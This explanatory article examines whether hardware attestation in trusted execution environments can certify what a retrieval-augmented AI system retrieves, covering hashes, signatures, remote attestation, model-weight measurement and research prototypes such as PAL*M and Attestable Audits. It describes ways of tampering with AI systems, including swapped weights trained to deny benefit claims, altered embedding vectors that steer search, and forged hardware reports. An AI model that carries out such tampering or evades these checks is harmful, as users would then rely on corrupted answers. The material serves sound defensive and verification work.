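# Can hardware attestation certify the integrity of what an AI system retrieves?

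## Retrieval systems and hardware attestation: the basics

A retrieval system is an AI system in which software looks up material and passes it to a language model before the model writes its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The material may come from a company's files, a law library, the open web or a tool such as a laboratory database.

Hardware attestation is a computer security technique in which a processor signs a statement of which software it loaded into a protected area of the machine. Someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the statement with what they expected. This is most useful in cloud computing, where customers run programs on machines they don't own. Retrieval systems raise a similar problem, because an answer depends on a model, a set of documents, a search index and perhaps some tools, and the person asking usually cannot inspect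 the servers that hold them. Whether attestation can give that person good grounds to believe that nobody tampered with any of these depends on how the two technologies work.

### One question on its way through the system

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for the highest safe daily dose of a drug for a particular patient. Long before the question, the operator gathered the documents that the assistant may search (the corpus) and cut them into passages of perhaps a few paragraphs. The operator then ran each passage through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a vector (a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers). Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Finally, the operator stored the vectors, often in compressed form, in an index built for fast searching.

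The nurse's question goes through the same embedding model and becomes a vector q. The search program looks for passages whose vectors p lie nearest to q, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

A value close to 1 means the two vectors point almost the same way. Comparing q with every vector takes too long in a large corpus, so many indexes examine only the promising regions and return neighbours that are probably the nearest. The program copies the text of the best few passages into the prompt. It may also call a tool, here the laboratory's database, for the patient's latest kidney test. The language model then processes the whole prompt and produces the answer piece by piece.

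An attacker who wanted the nurse to get a wrong dose could tamper with several parts of the system, and in each case the nurse would see an ordinary-looking answer. The attacker could change the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the language model or the embedding model, or the program that runs the search and assembles the prompt. Either change can make the same prompt produce a different answer. The attacker could also edit the dose in a passage, or leave every document alone and alter the guideline's vector so that the search misses the guideline and returns an outdated leaflet instead. The kidney result could also be changed, either in the database or on its way back from it.

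### Hashes, signatures and authenticated encryption

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-384, which AMD's processors use for attestation, produces 384 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of a dosing guideline gives a completely different one. A good hash function makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. A hospital that stored the hash of its approved guideline can therefore detect an alteration by computing the hash again and comparing the two. This check can't show whether the approved guideline was correct, and it fails if an attacker can replace the stored hash along with the file.

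Digital signatures deal with that last weakness by tying a message to the holder of a key. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes a signature from the private key and the hash of the message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The checker still needs to know whose public key it is, so another party can sign a certificate stating that the key belongs to a given person or device. Certificates form chains that start from a root key the checker already holds and trusts, with each key used to sign the certificate for the next.

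Encryption hides data but does not by itself stop anyone from altering it. An attacker who flips bits in an encrypted message may corrupt the contents without being able to read them, and the receiver may not notice. Authenticated encryption adds a tag, computed from the encrypted data and a secret key that sender and receiver share. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the company's chips use one such method, AES-GCM, with 256-bit keys. Both ends also count messages and include the count in the computation, so an old message that is sent again fails the check. The white paper loosely calls the tag a digital signature, but both ends hold the same key, so either could have made the tag, and it proves nothing to an outsider. Authenticated encryption can protect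 the guideline's text on its way to a graphics processor, but the operator needs a signature to prove anything to the hospital afterwards.

### What a trusted execution environment isolates, and from whom

On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones) can read and write the memory of every virtual machine. A dishonest administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, could replace a passage in memory just before the model processes it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor meant to prevent this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version, whose designers assumed a hostile hypervisor from the start. The chip encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. The hardware also checks relevant memory accesses against a table to detect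 whether the hypervisor has substituted pages, restored old contents or remapped addresses.

The host, meaning the machine's operator and all the software outside the TEE, still has considerable power. It schedules the virtual machine and can pause or stop it, so a TEE can't guarantee that an answer will arrive. It also runs the disks and the network. Because the host is untrusted, the software inside the TEE has to protect any data that passes through them by other means, such as encryption. This matters for a retrieval system because a large corpus is normally stored on disk. Researchers have also broken the TEE's isolation on several generations of hardware.

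TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an enclave, which holds part of one program and shuts out even the operating system around it. Intel describes this as the smallest trust boundary it offers, but it requires specialised programming. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, which runs a standard operating system. This makes it far easier to move in an existing search engine or model server, but everyone must then trust the entire operating system, and an attacker can exploit a flaw in its kernel through ordinary input.

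AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines do the same job with different components. On AMD chips, a separate small processor with its own firmware, the AMD Secure Processor, manages keys and signs reports. Intel uses a software module, the TDX Module, which the main processor measures and runs in a special mode alongside the hypervisor. An Intel white paper lists that module, the processor hardware and a "quoting enclave" among TDX's trusted components, and leaves out the BIOS, the host's operating system, the administrator and attached devices. The quoting enclave is part of SGX, an older Intel technology. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) points out that TDX uses SGX enclaves internally to start attestation, so a customer who chose TDX still depends on SGX.

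Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which sit outside the CPU's protected memory. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs extend this protection to the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) stress in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the GPU has to work with a confidential virtual machine, which holds the sensitive code and data first and has full rights to configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine therefore undermines the GPU's protection as well. The GPU reserves a protected region of its memory, and a firewall keeps the host out. The CPU and GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared buffer that the host can read.

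NVIDIA's GPU generations differ in what they protect. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory. In the multi-GPU mode that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, the links between Hopper GPUs also carry unencrypted data, but the later Blackwell generation encrypts those links. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the newer Rubin chips as confidential GPUs.

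Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same machine with protection on and off. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% in well-configured setups and by 30 to 40% in standard configurations. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which makes attestation tools, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

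### Remote attestation, step by step

Isolation alone gives the hospital no evidence. A dishonest operator could run the assistant on an ordinary virtual machine and simply call it confidential. Remote attestation is the procedure for telling the difference, and Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, supply its vocabulary. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet standards, though it is an informational text and not itself a standard. It distinguishes these roles:

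- The attester is the machine under examination. It produces evidence, such as a signed report.
- The verifier appraises that evidence.
- The relying party acts on the verifier's result. In the example this is the hospital.
- The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can produce honest evidence.
- The reference value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect.

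One organisation may fill several of these roles, and the hospital could run its own verifier.

The procedure starts when the machine does. As the confidential virtual machine loads, the hardware takes a measurement, a hash of what goes into memory. On SEV-SNP the AMD Secure Processor works through the memory page by page, and each step folds in the result of the one before:

Dₙ = SHA-384(Dₙ₋₁, SHA-384(contents of page n), address, page type, permissions)

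The final value depends on every measured byte and on the order and position of those bytes, so the same code loaded at different addresses gives a different result. According to Asad and colleagues, the value in a typical launch covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel with its start-up files and options, and the initial state of the processor. It doesn't cover files that the machine later opens from disk or downloads. Intel's TDX is more flexible. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software, notes that SGX and SEV-SNP report a single measurement, while TDX has five measurement registers, four of which software can update while the machine runs.

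Next, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The virtual machine asks the hardware for a report and includes the nonce in a 64-byte field that it can fill with any data. If the report comes back with the nonce and a valid signature, this shows that the report is new and not a replay of an earlier one. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that a claim may be much older than the signature on it. For example, the hardware may have computed a launch measurement weeks earlier. The virtual machine can also use the field for the hash of a longer document or of an encryption key, so that the hardware's signature covers that document or key.

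An SEV-SNP report is about a kilobyte long. Besides the measurement and the 64 bytes, it contains the chip's identifier and firmware versions, and settings such as whether the host may use debugging functions, which a production system should forbid. The AMD Secure Processor signs the report with a key derived from the firmware version and from secrets fused into that particular chip. A firmware update therefore changes the key, and a verifier can refuse reports from firmware with known vulnerabilities.

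To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of certificates. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for the processor family, the intermediate key signs the certificate for the individual chip, and the chip's key signs the report. The verifier should check for revoked certificates and keep its own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. Intel's chain is similar. The machine produces a signed "quote". According to *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025), the verifier checks the quote against certificates, revocation lists and firmware information from an Intel service. Data centres can run these checks themselves without a constant connection to Intel.

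A valid certificate chain shows only that a genuine chip made the report. Any AMD customer can get a validly signed report for a malicious program, so the verifier compares the measurement in the report with a reference value, the measurement of the software that should be running. Someone has to compute that value beforehand by building the same software, and the build must be identical to the last byte, because a different timestamp in one file changes the hash.

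The GPU needs its own check. In the setup that Gu and colleagues examined on the H100, a verifier inside the confidential virtual machine requests the GPU's certificates and a signed report with 64 measurement records. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed list of approved values for that driver and firmware and compares each record with the list. NVIDIA makes the device, endorses it and supplies the reference values.

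Finally, the relying party decides whether to trust the machine. The machine may get a result from the verifier and present it to relying parties, as a traveller presents a passport. Alternatively, the relying party may forward the evidence to a verifier and wait for the answer, as an employer does with a background check. By default, the relying party should treat the machine as unfit. The hospital's policy might allow patient data to go only to machines that pass, and only for an hour after each check.

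Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working example close to a retrieval system: an AI agent that calls tools, with a guardrail (a program that screens its inputs and answers) inside a TEE from Amazon. For each exchange, the TEE puts a hash of the question x and the response r, Hash(x, r), into the signed report, so the user can check that the response came from a run of the measured program. Verification failed, as it should, in all ten trials where the researchers altered a line of the guardrail's code, all hundred where they altered a byte of the report, and all hundred where they altered the text of the response. These trials confirm that the checks work as designed, but they did not include attempts to break the TEE itself. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it about 5, while running inside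 the TEE slowed the guardrail and the agent's responses by 25 to 38%. The language model and the web search ran on outside services, so the report covers the code that called them but not what those services did.

### Who remains trusted

With attestation, the hospital no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the cloud operator's staff, but it must trust the chip maker instead. According to Asad and colleagues, this means trusting AMD to keep backdoors out of the silicon, protect the root keys, ship firmware without exploitable flaws, and distribute certificates honestly. A confidential GPU requires similar trust in NVIDIA, and much of its design is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to piece it together from patents, open driver code and intercepted traffic. SEV-SNP also assumes that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the hardware. In a cloud data centre, that is usually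 the same company whose hypervisor the design treats as hostile.

Users must also still trust the developers of the measured code. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is any good. If the developers built in a backdoor, the hardware will accurately measure and sign the backdoored version. Code written in good faith can also work poorly. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the content-safety guardrail, which used Llama Guard 3 to make its decisions, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a flawless proof that the guardrail ran would not have given a user any more protection than that.

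Whoever sets the reference values decides what counts as the right software, and Birkholz and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change those values defeats the process. With SEV-SNP, for example, the owner of a virtual machine can sign the expected measurement before launch, and verifiers may then accept any machine launched under that owner's key without knowing the measurement. This spares them from tracking every legitimate update, but they accept whatever the key holder approves. If the hospital takes its reference values from the company that runs the assistant, it learns only that the company is running software the company approved. To learn more, it needs someone independent to read the code, build it and compute the hash.

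## What would have to be true for attestation to certify retrieval

A verifier that accepts an attestation report has established that a genuine chip signed a statement about certain software. Someone who acts on an AI system's answer needs to know that the answer rests on sound material, which is a much larger claim. Getting from the first claim to the second takes seven premises, and how much they prove depends on what "integrity" means.

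### Three meanings of integrity

People who ask about a document's integrity may want to know whether it is unaltered, whether it comes from the named source, or whether it is correct. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) has a separate term for each. "Data integrity" means that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost through unauthorised action or accident. "Data origin authentication" is confirmation that data comes from the source it claims. "Correctness integrity" means that the information is accurate and consistent, though Shirey warns that this term is neither well known nor precisely defined. The glossary also contains "source integrity", which concerns whether the source deserves trust rather than whether the data came from it.

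A text can have some of these properties without the others, as an invented benefits office illustrates. The office's AI assistant answers questions from leaflets that a national ministry publishes and the office's staff approve. This year, people with up to $16,000 in savings can receive housing support. Suppose a writer at the ministry drops a zero, so the leaflet gives the limit as $1,600. If the office approves the leaflet and nobody changes it afterwards, the text is unaltered and really from the ministry, but wrong. Now suppose a private company prints its own leaflet under the ministry's letterhead, with the correct limit, and the office approves that one. The text is correct and unaltered since approval, but the ministry never wrote it.

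The other combinations can arise just as easily. If a technician notices the missing zero and fixes it directly in the office's database, the text is correct, but the change was not approved. If someone replaces this year's leaflet with last year's, the office has a genuine ministry text, but not the one its staff approved.

Shirey points out that nobody can confirm where a message came from if someone changed it along the way. A digital signature therefore verifies both the message's origin and that it hasn't been altered, but not that its content is correct.

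In July 2025, the US Social Security Administration emailed benefit recipients that, under a new tax law, nearly 90% of beneficiaries would no longer pay federal income tax on their benefits. Fortune (2025) called the email misleading. OPB's *What Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act means for taxes* (2025) reports the government's own estimate that almost two-thirds of recipients already paid no such tax because their incomes were too low. The agency later removed a statement about a $6,000 deduction from a news release with similar text. The email came from the right agency and nobody had tampered with it, so a check of its signature and hash would have found nothing wrong.

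Security specialists disagree about whether "integrity" includes correctness. Bruce Schneier's essay *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) distinguishes a narrow sense (nobody tampered with the data) from a broad one (the data is accurate from collection to deletion). In the broad sense, a system that fails to guarantee accuracy has suffered a breach even if nobody manipulated anything. One reader objected in the comments that garbage has integrity as long as it arrives unchanged. The dispute is partly about terminology, but a buyer who assumes the broad sense could badly misread a promise made in the narrow one.

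C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a standard for recording where images and other media come from. The guiding principles quoted in its *Content Credentials* rule out judging whether such a record is "good" or "bad". Software that follows the standard checks only that the record belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering.

### The seven premises

The office's assistant searches 1,024 approved passages, uses one language model, and gets current payment rates from one remote service run by the ministry. The office rents a confidential virtual machine and a confidential GPU from a cloud company. A program at the office checks the machine's attestation report before sending any claimant's details.

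A caseworker asks whether a claimant with $12,000 in savings can get housing support, and how much. If everything works, the search finds the passage with the $16,000 limit, the rates service returns $210 a week, and the assistant answers that the claimant qualifies for $210 a week. For the caseworker to rely on that answer because the report checked out, all of these must be true:

1. The measurement covers the program and the weights that matter.
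2. Nothing relevant changed after the measurement.
3. The passages are the approved, current ones.
4. The index corresponds to those passages.
5. The tool results are authentic, and the report belongs to the machine that answered.
6. The hardware's signature can be believed.
7. The approved material is itself sound.

Premises 1 to 6 support the conclusion that the assistant worked from unaltered material, but only premise 7 adds that the material was fit to rely on.

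Premise 1 is needed because the hardware may have hashed less than the office cares about, for example the program but not the weights of the language model or the embedding model. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that cloud providers often supply part of the code inside a confidential virtual machine, and that the attestation report may leave some of it out. Sometimes the omission is deliberate. Jin and colleagues measured only the guardrail and the code around it, and loaded the agent after the measurement so that its developer could keep it private.

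The reference value also matters. *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025), guidance from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, warns that a verifier may keep accepting old versions of a program that have known flaws. The measurement then matches an approved value that the office no longer has good reason to approve.

Even a complete measurement covers only one moment, so the argument needs premise 2. The assistant may run for weeks after launch, and ANSSI notes that a confidential workload can gain new memory pages that the report does not reflect.

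The documents need a separate premise because they change on a different schedule from the program. If the ministry revises a few leaflets every month, the office won't want to rebuild and remeasure the whole system each time. It could instead keep a manifest, a signed list of the approved passages with their hashes and a version number. Premise 3 requires the passages to be current as well as approved, since last year's leaflet still has a valid signature.

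Approved text isn't enough either, since altered vectors can steer the search while all 1,024 passages stay intact. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) point out in *Signed but Steerable* that a signature on a package of text and ready-made vectors proves who published it, but not that the vectors encode the text. Premise 4 adds the requirement that they do.

Nobody can approve tool results in advance, because they don't exist until the assistant asks for them. The office can only check that the $210 reply came from the ministry's service and arrived unchanged, so for tool results a check of origin has to replace approval.

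Premise 5 applies the same test of origin to the attestation report. ANSSI observes that a genuine report, taken alone, shows only that a TEE somewhere produced it. A dishonest operator could keep one protected machine to produce reports and answer the caseworker from another. A nonce does not prevent this, since the operator can pass it on to the protected machine. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes, so that a verifier cannot mistake one machine's good report for another's.

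If premise 6 fails, the office loses its evidence for premises 1 and 2, and for the link between the report and the machine, even if all three hold. The office knows the measurement only through a signed report, so an attacker with a chip's signing key could forge a report containing any measurement. ANSSI notes that such keys have leaked in the past through attacks on the hardware.

Comparing hashes cannot settle premise 7, which mostly concerns the documents but also applies to the program and the weights, because an attacker may tamper with them before anyone approves them. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* lists an example from 2020, in which Russian hackers broke into the process that SolarWinds used to package its software. About 18,000 customers received malicious code, and nobody noticed for 14 months. Those customers had exactly the software that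 the company released, so a reference value computed from that release would have matched their copies.

### What the argument does and does not deliver

The argument needs every premise, so small doubts add up. Suppose the office is 95% sure of each of premises 1 to 6. If the premises were independent, its confidence in all six together would be

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

or about 74%. They are probably not independent, since one corrupt administrator at the cloud company might be able to undermine several at once. Without that assumption, the office can be sure only that the figure is at least 1 − 6 × 0.05, or 70%. The percentages are invented, but they show why strong evidence for one premise can't make up for weak evidence on another.

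An answer can be right even if one of the premises is false. An attacker might alter the vectors for passages on fishing permits without affecting a question about housing. But the caseworker would then be right by luck, and the attestation report would have given no grounds for confidence. If all seven premises are true, they establish only that the answer rests on sound material. The search may still miss the best passage, or the model may misread a correct, current rule it was given.

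Secrecy is separate from integrity, because an assistant could leak every passage and still quote each one accurately. *SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026) surveyed ways of keeping prompts and documents hidden from a cloud operator, and found no design that keeps a retrieval system confidential from query to answer. That gap matters a great deal to claimants, whose savings and addresses pass through the system.

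Even with good evidence for every premise, someone has to decide whether to rely on the system. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. Attestation supplies evidence of trustworthiness. The office might reasonably accept that evidence for a general question about housing support but have a person check any answer that would stop a family's payments.

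### Seven incidents at the benefits office

In each incident below, one premise is false and the others hold. The caseworker asks the same question each time about the claimant with $12,000 in savings.

| Incident | What happens | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped weights | Before launch, an intruder replaces the language model's weights with a version trained to turn down borderline claims. The hardware measures the program but not the weights file. | 1 |
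| Code altered after launch | An intruder changes the running program so that it drops the savings passage from the prompt, and the model guesses. | 2 |
| Last year's signed corpus restored | The host puts back an old copy of the disk. Every passage has a valid signature, but the savings limit is last year's $10,000, and the assistant turns the claimant down. | 3 |
| Altered vectors | The text stays intact, but someone changes the vector for the savings passage. The search returns a passage about another benefit, with a limit of $6,000. | 4 |
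| Altered rates reply | Someone between the ministry's service and the assistant changes $210 a week to $120. | 5 |
| Forged hardware report | An attacker with a stolen signing key writes a perfect report for an unprotected server. The office accepts it, and the attacker can then change anything on that server. | 6 |
| A false rule, properly signed | The official responsible for approvals signs a passage that gives the limit as $1,600, and the assistant quotes it faithfully. | 7 |

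The caseworker could not tell most of these incidents apart, because the restored corpus, the altered vectors and the false rule all produce a polite refusal with a supporting passage. The swapped weights may well do the same.

Small changes in the story would also put an incident under a different premise. If the intruder replaced the weights a week after the hardware had measured them, the swap would break premise 2. If a ministry employee typed $120 into the ministry's own database, the reply would be authentic and arrive unchanged, and the fault would fall under premise 7. The office therefore needs to know what changed, when, and where before it can tell which safeguard should have caught the change.

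## Measuring the model weights and the program

In the first incident at the benefits office, an intruder replaced the language model's weights, and the attestation report still matched its reference value. The report matched because, by default, the machine reads a large model from disk only after the launch measurement. Premise 1 holds for the weights only if the measured software then checks them.

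### From the firmware to the model file

The chain of measurements works by having each piece of software check the next one before using it. Tinfoil, a company that runs language models in confidential virtual machines for paying customers, describes a complete example in Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*:

1. The processor measures the boot firmware, the first code to run in the virtual machine.
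2. The measurement also covers the operating system's kernel, its start-up files and its command line. The command line contains the hash of a configuration file.
3. During boot, the software compares the configuration file on disk with that hash.
4. The configuration file lists the approved container images (packaged programs, such as the server that runs the model) and gives one hash for each set of weights. The kernel checks the weights against that hash.
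5. The model server starts.

Anyone who alters the weights also has to alter the configuration file to match, and then the command line. Changing the command line changes the measurement in the signed report, so the launch measurement covers the weights even though the processor has never read them.

On Intel's TDX, a developer can instead record later items in the registers that software may update while the machine runs. Software can't write a chosen value into such a register. It can only extend it:

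Rₙ = SHA-384(Rₙ₋₁, SHA-384(item n))

A program can therefore add an entry for a model file but can't erase one.

The measured code can either refuse all but the approved weights, as Tinfoil's does, or load any weights and report their hash. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes the second arrangement for a company that keeps its weights secret but runs them on an open-source server. The server hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the result in the report's free field, in an updatable register or in a measured log. A verifier can trust the hash because it has checked the code that computed it. In this arrangement the launch measurement doesn't depend on the model, so if the benefits office compared only that measurement with its reference value, it would accept the intruder's weights, even though the same report contained evidence of the swap.

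### Ways to bind a file of 100 gigabytes or more

The simplest method is to hash the whole weights file. This detects any change to the file, including a provider quietly substituting a compressed version of the model to save money. The measured code has to hash the copy it has already loaded into protected memory, because the host controls the disk and could supply one file for the check and another for use.

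The time needed to hash a model is proportional to its size. Chantasantitam and colleagues, whose PAL\*M system is described below, took about 27 seconds to hash a 15-gigabyte model. At that rate, 100 gigabytes would take about three minutes. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, hash the model once, at start-up, and reuse the hash in later attestations. The reused hash is valid as long as the weights in memory don't change.

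A hash tree avoids having to read the whole file first. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes the company's version, called Modelwrap. The software cuts the file into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until one 32-byte root hash remains. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, but the tree is only four levels deep, so checking one block takes only a few hashes. A Linux kernel component called dm-verity checks blocks on every read from disk and returns an error if one doesn't match. The model server needs no changes.

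The hash tree adds little storage. Each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte hash, an overhead of 0.78%, and Tinfoil measured about 0.8% in total. Preparing the largest model it tried, the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2, was a one-time step that took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks on. Once loaded, the model runs at full speed because its weights are in the GPU's memory, which dm-verity does not check.

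Neither method shows who made the model, but a signed manifest does, and a common format for these manifests has existed since June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in a bundle with its hash. One signature covers the whole list, which may include weights, settings, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model) and datasets. Publishers can sign with their existing company certificates, a bare key or Sigstore, a free public signing service. Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it had signed all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

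To verify a model, a user first checks the signature and then hashes every file again, according to the documentation of the reference software, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. Verifying a signed manifest therefore takes as much computing time as plain hashing, but the user only has to know in advance whose signature to accept, not the right hash. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) notes that the user decides which identities to trust before checking anything, and that a trusted signer may still have made a false claim.

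Tinfoil rejected model signing for its own service because a hostile hypervisor can alter the disk after the signature check. This is a good argument against checking a signature on download and then trusting the disk, but a weaker one against signing altogether, because measured code could verify the manifest's signature and then check the weights against its hashes as they enter protected memory.

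In the remaining method, the model owner keeps the weights secret by encrypting them and withholding the key. When the virtual machine starts, it generates a key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. The owner's key service checks the report against a policy and, if it passes, sends the decryption key, encrypted so that only this machine can read it. If the owner used authenticated encryption for the weights, the machine also rejects any that the host has altered. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model owner decides which measurements to approve, and a key-release authority enforces that decision. The authority and its staff must therefore also be trusted, and NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that the design does not cover.

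This arrangement protects the owner better than the user. The benefits office would learn that the weights came from someone who held the key, but that person could later encrypt a different model and the machine would decrypt it too. A user who wants to know which model is running still needs a hash. For private models, Tinfoil uses encryption to keep the weights secret and the root hash to identify them.

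| Method | What it detects | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | Any difference from the expected weights | Who made them | About 27 s for 15 GB in PAL\*M |
| Hash tree, checked on each read | The same, block by block | Who made them | 0.8% more storage, about 80% longer loading in Tinfoil's tests |
| Signed manifest | Any change since signing, or a signature from the wrong publisher | Changes after the check, and old versions with valid signatures | Hashing every file, plus looking after keys |
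| Authenticated encryption with controlled key release | Changes by anyone without the key | Which model the key holder encrypted | Decryption, plus a key service and its policy |

The same methods work for the embedding model, which premise 1 also covers. This model can be far smaller than the language model, and Tinfoil prepared a 549-megabyte model in five seconds. The bigger risk is that someone forgets to include it in the measurement.

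### The GPU's separate report

A GPU's signed report describes the GPU itself. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for a server with eight NVIDIA Blackwell chips. For each chip, it lists the hardware type, the driver and firmware versions, whether their measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, and whether debugging is off, but it doesn't identify the model. A GPU loaded with the intruder's weights would produce the same report, so evidence about the weights has to come from the measured code on the processor's side.

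The relying party also needs to know that the GPU in the report is the one doing the work, because an attacker might otherwise submit a passing report from a GPU elsewhere. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the processor's evidence itself, passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, and includes NVIDIA's signed verdict in its own. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, likewise puts the GPU's evidence into one combined report for each machine. Combining the verdicts shows that both components passed, but does not by itself show that they are connected.

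One such link is the encrypted session between processor and GPU. In PAL\*M, the two exchange keys while the virtual machine starts, and the machine's signed quote covers that exchange. On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid benchmarked, the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of attestations passes. Tinfoil's measured boot software checks each GPU and stops the boot if one fails. A customer who verifies the processor's report therefore knows that the machine ran the GPU check.

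Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are trying to standardise the combined result. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) propose that a relying party should release secrets only if every component has passed and the verifier has established that they belong together. Their format has a field for whether the components are provably bound, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, which is odd, given that the rule depends on this information.

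The draft also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check and that GPUs don't share the released secrets over direct links such as NVLink. The second assumption is a problem for large models. The H100 in the PAL\*M experiments has 94 gigabytes of memory, so a 554-gigabyte model has to run across several GPUs, which normally exchange data over those links.

### PAL\*M: attesting what a model did, and with which data

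Researchers have also tried to attest what a system did with its weights. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system to attest statements such as "this model produced this answer to this question" or "this model came from fine-tuning that one on this dataset". Measured code inside a TDX virtual machine hashes an operation's inputs, runs the operation on the GPU and hashes the outputs. The code then adds the operation's name, the requester's challenge, and the input and output measurements to the data that the hardware signs. For a single answer, the measurements cover the question, the weights, the tokenizer, the answer and the GPU's attestation.

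Training data posed a harder problem. A dataset may be too large for protected memory, so the program reads records from the untrusted disk as it needs them, in random order. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the hashes of the records together:

MSH = ∏ h(dᵢ, i)

Here dᵢ is record i, and the multiplication is done in a finite field defined by a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the random order of sampling doesn't affect the result. Including i prevents the host from substituting one record for another without changing the result. The code hashes each record as it reads it, so the measurement describes the data the program used, even if the host changes the disk before or afterwards.

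The prototype ran on an Intel Xeon server with one H100. The comparison runs also used TDX, so the differences measure what PAL\*M adds to ordinary confidential computing.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 questions, same model | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Fine-tuning the same model, data on disk | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
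| Running the MMLU benchmark, data on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Computing statistics on a text dataset, data on disk | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |

The abstract gives the overhead as under 11% for common operations. This is lower than the 13% in the table because Chantasantitam and colleagues calculate it as a share of the total run time, including the extra time. For a single question, hashing the weights took almost all the extra time, while the attestation itself took less than a second. A service that hashed the weights only once could therefore attest each answer with fairly little extra time.

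Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. The protocol's guarantees held in that model, which assumes sound hardware, leaves out side channels and physical attacks, and treats the virtual machine and its GPU as a single unit.

For a retrieval system, the main gap is that PAL\*M has no operation for searching a corpus. If the benefits office used PAL\*M, the hash of the question could cover the entire prompt, including the passage about the $16,000 limit. An auditor with a copy of the prompt could then confirm that the model received exactly that text. But the evidence would not show whether the passage came from the approved corpus or why the search returned it.

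### Attestable Audits: tying a benchmark result to a model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to confirm that the model answering them passed a given safety test. The test has to run without the auditor seeing the weights or the model's owner seeing the test questions, so each side encrypts its part and sends it to a TEE. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the weights, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log. When the model is later deployed, another TEE fetches the statement, hashes the weights it received and stops if that hash doesn't match the one in the statement. With each answer, the user gets signed evidence linking the model, the question, the answer and the score.

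The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so the researchers used a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Toxic answers made up 2.4% of cases in the enclave and 2.6% on the GPU.

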